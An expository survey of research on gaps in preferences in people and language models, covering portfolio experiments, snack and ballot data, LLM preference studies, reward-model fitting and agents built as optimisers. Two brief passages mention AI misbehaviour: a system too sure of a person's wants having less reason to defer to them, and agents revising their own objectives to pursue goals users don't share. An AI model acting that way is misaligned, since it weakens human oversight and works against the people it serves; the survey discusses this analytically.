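The last column shows the loss from the choice under the least favorable probability in the range. Doubling the width of the range roughly doubles the number of undominated portfolios but more than triples the largest loss. If the investor could trade tenths of a security, the menu would be ten times as long, but about a fifth of it would still be undominated with the 40–60 range. With a fixed number of independent criteria, by contrast, the undominated share falls as the menu grows.

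Wider gaps also make the investor slower to trade. With the 40–60 range, holding 50 of each security is undominated while the first costs between 0.67 and 1.5 times as much as the second. With the 30–70 range, the limits are 0.43 and 2.33. An investor who trades only for something they prefer would not trade while the price ratio is between those limits.

### What inconsistent portfolios reveal

Researchers can look for gaps in real portfolio choices without asking people about them. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among portfolios of three securities, whose prices varied from choice to choice. One state had a known probability of a third, and the probabilities of the other two were unknown.

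Their basic score is the largest fraction of each budget at which a person's inconsistencies disappear. A person with a score of 0.95 may waste up to 5 per cent of their money through inconsistent choices. Only 20 participants were perfectly consistent, but the median score was about 0.96. A similar experiment with known probabilities gave nearly the same result, which agrees with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that imprecise beliefs aren't the main source of gaps.

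Stricter scores test whether choices also fit expected utility, or a looser family of models that allows for aversion to unknown probabilities. For the looser family, 68 per cent of people scored above 0.9, compared with 29 per cent for expected utility. This difference isn't evidence of gaps, because preferences are complete in well-known models from the looser family. In one, a person ranks every portfolio by its expected utility under the least favourable probabilities.

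Dembo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inconsistency to separate incompleteness from intransitivity. In a reversal, a person chooses one portfolio when they could have had another for less, and on another occasion chooses the second when they could have had the first. In a longer cycle, they choose A over B, B over C and C over A. With only two securities, anyone whose choices contain a longer cycle must also have made a reversal, but with three, a person can make a longer cycle without a reversal.

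All 134 inconsistent participants made reversals, and 25 of them also had longer cycles that contained no reversals. Dembo and colleagues treat reversals as failures of completeness and these longer cycles as failures of transitivity.

Reversals and longer cycles don't cleanly separate gaps from other causes of inconsistency. The ice-cream customer, for example, has transitive preferences, but gaps can still lead them to choose in a cycle of three, without a reversal, when they break ties with a badly ordered list. Reversals can also come from mistakes or changes of taste, and a person who always fills their gaps with the same completion would never make one. The scores measure how inconsistent people are, but they can't be used to count people's gaps.

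### Do more options mean more deferral?

Gerasimou cites research on shoppers, investors and voters, including a 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues, for the claim that people sometimes put off choosing because a menu is too large. This is called choice overload, and it can happen without any gaps in preference. Someone might choose one pension fund over each of fifty others when offered two at a time, then choose nothing from the full list because it is too much to work through.

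Gaps can also make deferral more common on longer menus. If a person compares headsets on two independent criteria and chooses only when one headset is best on both, they defer on half of two-headset menus and four fifths of five-headset menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no such increase. The odds of deferring on a menu of five were 0.97 times the odds on a menu of two, a difference well within chance.

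An indecisive personality seemed to matter more. The estimated odds of deferring were 5.6 times as high at the top of the indecisiveness scale as at the bottom, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. On short menus, uncertainty about one's own preferences may affect deferral more than the number of options does. Five headsets are probably too few to cause overload, so the experiment doesn't show what happens on a list of fifty.

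### Hard comparisons or different tastes

People with complete preferences may still choose inconsistently because some comparisons are hard. Two health insurance plans with different prices, hospitals and rules are difficult to compare, even if one is better for a given person. Researchers can test for difficulty by asking questions that have a right answer, such as which of two lotteries pays more on average. If people often get these wrong, similar mistakes may explain some of the apparent gaps in their preferences.

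Much of the evidence on difficult comparisons pools the choices of many people, which creates another problem. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time. KitKat beat fruit snacks 61 per cent of the time, and M&M's beat them 58 per cent of the time. KitKat looks like a large improvement on M&M's that makes almost no difference against fruit snacks, which is the pattern the small-improvement test is meant to detect.

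But differences in taste can produce exactly these figures even if everyone has complete preferences and never makes a mistake:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Si developed a test of whether different tastes are enough to explain pooled choices and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment on how similar images look. In both, different tastes explained the choices better than difficult comparisons did.

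This explanation doesn't fit every pattern. Suppose people choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80 per cent would rank A above B and B above C, and so A above C. The 60 per cent figure would suggest that A and C are hard to compare, but it wouldn't show whether people had a gap or a preference they struggled to work out.

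Pooled choices can still reveal missing preferences if something changes the choices without changing the preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, used the order of names on the ballot, which varied between precincts, in two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. The ballot didn't list the candidates' parties. If the order changes how people vote, some of them can't have had a settled ranking of the candidates. The order had a small but noticeable effect on the estimates. More than 20 per cent of the people who went to the polls didn't vote in these races, which may also indicate gaps. Many of these voters probably knew little about the candidates, so more information might have closed their gaps.

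### From small menus to large ones

Laboratory menus are short and describe every option in full. People choosing a flat or a career usually have to find the options first, and they may drop most of them after a glance. Experiments with two gambles or five headsets don't test whether people discard good options this way.

These experiments also measure how often gaps occur much better than how deep they are, and we can learn little about long menus from frequency alone. Suppose that 3 per cent of all pairs are gaps, as in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, and that a menu has a thousand options. If values are spread evenly and the gaps arise because a person can't rank options of nearly equal value, about 16 options stay undominated, and each falls short of the best by at most 1.5 per cent of the full range of values. If the gaps instead lie only between a group of 15 options and the other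 985, only the best option in each group stays undominated, but one could be far worse than the other.

Nielsen and Rigotti found that people reported gaps between gambles that were relatively far apart, which is evidence that nearly equal values don't explain every gap. To predict how people choose from long menus, experimenters would need to measure how much an option must improve to close a gap, especially among the options people like best.

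## Gaps in the preferences of language models

Researchers can put the same choice to a language model hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers, which they can't do with people. That should make gaps in preference easier to measure. But most studies have made models pick one of two options, which gives the models no way to report a gap.

### Completeness measured as confidence

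The best-known measurements come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and told them to answer only "A" or "B". Each model usually answered ten times per pair, with the outcomes in both orders, and the researchers took the share of answers in favour of an outcome as the probability that the model preferred it.

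Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how strongly, on average, a model's answers leaned towards one outcome over another. This confidence rose with the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Preference cycles became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled trios for the largest models. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices better for larger models.

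Confidence can understate or overstate how complete an agent's preferences are. An indifferent agent has complete preferences but gets a low score because it splits its answers. An agent with many gaps gets a perfect score if it always fills them with the same ranking.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by having each choose between two questions or two professional assignments and then start work on the one it chose. More capable models chose in cycles less often (a correlation of −0.67 for questions) and had stronger preferences (correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for assignments).

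Some models, however, often picked an option because of its position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for assignments, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Wang and colleagues count any resulting cycles as incoherence. A model with a gap in its preferences might also choose by position.

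### Letting models decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 per cent of answers were neutral, an indecision that forced choices had hidden.

The choices models volunteered were also more informative. The correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the ranking left out neutral answers. But answering "depends" isn't necessarily a sign of a gap, because a model with complete preferences over concrete cases could still say that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the case.

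A neutral option can also change what a model seems to value. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of countries using two rating scales. Scores were fairly uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a four-point scale without one produced a hierarchy of countries.

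Models are much more decisive in other settings. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney. Even when they could choose a coin flip, the models rarely expressed indecision, and they did so less often than people. Training on a small set of human decisions made the models more likely to express indecision, but they still didn't match people's uncertainty. A model's rate of neutral answers is therefore weak evidence of gaps in its preferences unless the setting and wording are held fixed.

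### A small-improvement test for models

Mazeika and colleagues give an example to support their view that always answering "A" signals indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. These answers fit indifference at about $3,000, but they also fit a local gap up to $9,000 wide. Telling the two apart would require offering a slightly larger sum, such as $3,100.

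The good fit of their utility functions doesn't rule out gaps either, because the functions give each outcome a spread as well as an average, and a wide spread can predict almost the same choices as a gap would. Suppose the car's value averages $3,000 with a standard deviation of $1,500, while sums of money have almost no spread. The fitted model would then predict that GPT-4o always prefers $3,100 to $3,000, but takes $3,100 over the car only 53 per cent of the time.

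A small-improvement test could go as follows:

1. Find two options, X and Y, between which the model splits its answers when the wording stays fixed and the order varies.
2. Improve X slightly to make X+, and check that the model nearly always picks X+ over X in both orders.
3. Offer the model X+ against Y.

| Reason for the split between X and Y | X+ against X | X+ against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Picks X+ | Picks X+ |
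| Preferential gap | Picks X+ | Still splits |
| Always picks the same position | Splits | Splits |

Keeping the wording fixed rules out the explanation that the model prefers X under one wording and Y under another. Twenty answers to the last question would usually be enough, because a model choosing evenly at random would pick X+ at least 18 times in only about one test in 5,000. Repeating the test with larger improvements would measure how deep the gap is.

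Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran this test, but Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) came closer in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, with a statistical test of seven open-weight models. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If its choices come from one ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item, the rate at which it picks A over C should be at least as high as the higher of those two rates.

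A gap breaks this rule. The ice-cream customer always picks mint chocolate chip over mint and splits evenly between mint and pistachio. By the rule, the customer should always pick mint chocolate chip over pistachio, but still splits evenly between those two. For nearly every model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than one noisy ranking could explain, and the pattern remained when they held wording and order fixed.

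But the violations also appeared in factual questions, such as which of two cities has more people. The choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B were best explained by several rankings of 50 cities. Some of these rankings put Denver third, but the most common one put it 41st. So the test detects factual confusion as well as gaps in preferences.

Chawla and colleagues model each answer as coming from one of up to five rankings, picked at random. This mixture often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings varied widely. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for moral dilemmas, cities and the half-lives of isotopes, but about three for jokes.

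If a model does answer this way, it has a gap between two options whenever its rankings disagree about them and slightly improving one option doesn't change how any ranking orders the pair. Its choices then match unanimity preferences with random tie-breaking. In the snack experiment, a similar pattern could come from pooling people with different tastes, but here the conflicting rankings belong to one model. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the model's choices look as if it had separate rankings, not that such rankings exist inside it.

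### The same problem in training data

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the people choosing usually can't say that they find the answers incomparable. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick differently when the same pair comes up again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to a system that assumes complete preferences. This could affect safety. In an earlier model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system that is too sure what a person wants has less reason to defer to that person if it considers them irrational.

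Forced choices can also distort what the system learns. Reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer, commonly give each answer a score and assume that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Suppose people always choose mint chocolate chip over mint but split evenly between pistachio and either one. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores put pistachio in the middle. The model then predicts that 68 per cent of people will choose mint chocolate chip over pistachio and 68 per cent pistachio over mint, although people have no preference in either case. It also predicts that only 82 per cent will choose mint chocolate chip over mint, although everyone does.

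In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" option for annotators would solve the problem, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Small-improvement questions would avoid part of this difficulty, since annotators would only have to make further choices. But developers would have to collect several comparisons instead of the one they collect now.

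Training on such data might make models more decisive than the people they learned from. The trend towards stronger preferences in more capable models doesn't test this, because Wang and colleagues had no versions of the models from before this training for comparison.

### Reasoning about someone else's gaps

An assistant acting for a user also has to notice when the user's stated preferences don't settle a choice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b can do this. Each model answered 30 questions of each type.

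One type of question gave a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and jambalaya. The ranking doesn't show whether they would prefer pizza and jambalaya to sushi and burgers. A lexicographic rule picks the bundle with the best single item, which here is the one with pizza.

With rankings of 50 items, all four models answered correctly whenever one bundle was better item by item. When neither was, they followed the lexicographic rule in 83 to 100 per cent of answers. Only GPT-5.2 ever answered that the comparison was undetermined, and it did so 17 per cent of the time. The models seldom stated that they were assuming the rule. Describing the ranking in ordinary language didn't help the two models that Hosseini and colleagues retested.

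The lexicographic rule is a consistent way to fill gaps, since it creates no cycles and never picks a bundle that is worse item by item. But following it can mean giving up a great deal of value, and the models followed it even when choosing between one item and more than twenty slightly worse ones. Suppose the items' values fall by one per rank, from 50 to 1. The fifth item is worth 46, while the next twenty together are worth 710.

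Another type of question listed comparisons between pairs of items and asked whether these implied a preference between another pair. With 100 items and 150 comparisons, some answers required following a chain of nine comparisons. Claude and Gemini always found these chains, but GPT-5.2 found only 17 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 23 per cent, often declaring the items incomparable after an incomplete search. When no chain existed, Claude made the opposite mistake, never recognising that the items were incomparable with this many items and comparisons.

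Adding the option "not enough information to decide" helped the models recognise nearly all the incomparable pairs, but it cut Claude's accuracy from 100 to 33 per cent on pairs linked by a chain. Such an option can make a model more likely to report a gap without making it better at identifying where the gaps are.

Longer lists caused further errors. When complete rankings grew from 100 to 200 items, accuracy at naming the item in a given position fell from at least 97 per cent to between 50 and 68 per cent. Accuracy at putting four items in the person's order fell to between 45 and 80 per cent. Accuracy at counting how many agents preferred one item to another fell at even smaller sizes. GPT-5.2's dropped from 100 to 40 per cent when the size went from 50 to 100.

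Those questions all had definite answers, so the errors came from handling long inputs, not from gaps in preference. Letting the models write and run code removed these errors. But the models with code were always wrong on incomparable bundles, because they wrote their assumptions into the programs.

### Agents built as optimisers

Wang argues that this failure to recognise gaps is built into AI agents designed as optimisers. Wang distinguishes recognising that two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, from resolving the choice between them.

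Many optimisers combine their objectives into one score. A self-driving car's planner, for example, may add up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and take the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably, without claiming that the weights are morally correct. Since every path gets a total, any two paths are either equal or one is better.

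Other optimisers discard only dominated options. One study of liver transplants in the United States simulated hundreds of allocation rules and compared them on outcomes including total deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. It left the choice among undominated rules to policymakers. Two undominated rules may be incommensurable, equally good, or easy to rank once somebody weighs the objectives.

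According to Wang, an agent that can't recognise incommensurability will misrepresent people who think that no exact weights are correct, and those people may be right not to trust it with important decisions. The proposed remedy is an ensemble of scoring functions with slightly different weights. The agent reports a hard choice whenever the functions differ on which option scores higher.

Wang's proposed ensemble would give the agent unanimity preferences over a range of trade-offs, and such preferences can leave few pairs unranked. The proposal also suggests that the limitation comes from relying on a single score rather than from optimisation itself. Wang hasn't tested the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive.

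Once an agent recognises a hard choice, Wang considers three ways to proceed:

- It can refer the choice to a person, but this is too slow for driving or high-speed trading.
- It can pick at random, which is fast and may be fair, but could weaken any accountability the agent has.
- It can revise its own objectives until it has a preference, as people sometimes do. Wang knows of no technology that does this as autonomously as people do, and warns that it could lead agents to pursue goals their users don't share.

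Wang doubts that the argument about optimisers applies directly to language models, which may only be playing the part of a decision-maker when they recommend an option. Wang also holds that choices alone can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. The small-improvement test can rule out equality, so that part of the claim is too strong. The claim is more convincing for uncertainty, because a model whose estimate of the car's value varies between answers would also seem to have a gap.

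### Capability and completeness

More capable models make steadier choices, which could be because they have fewer gaps in their preferences or because they fill the gaps the same way each time. Forced choices can't distinguish between these explanations. The lexicographic answers show that models can fill gaps consistently, at least when reasoning about someone else's preferences, but also that a consistent way of breaking ties can be a bad one.

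A single ranking isn't a reliable sign of competence either. One ranking fitted the choices of OLMo 3 7B, a small model, about the half-lives of isotopes. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with no knowledge of a subject may settle on one uninformative ranking, while those with partial knowledge switch between several.

The link between capability and completeness is also only a correlation across models. The capability scores came from separate tests, and none of these studies changed how complete a model's preferences were to measure the effect on its performance. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models tested by Mazeika and colleagues named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

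These results suggest that a model can be useful without a settled ranking of abstract values, since all 24 models in *Mind the Gap* gave neutral answers to almost half or more of the comparisons. They don't show that capable models owe their competence to nearly complete preferences or to good tie-breaking.
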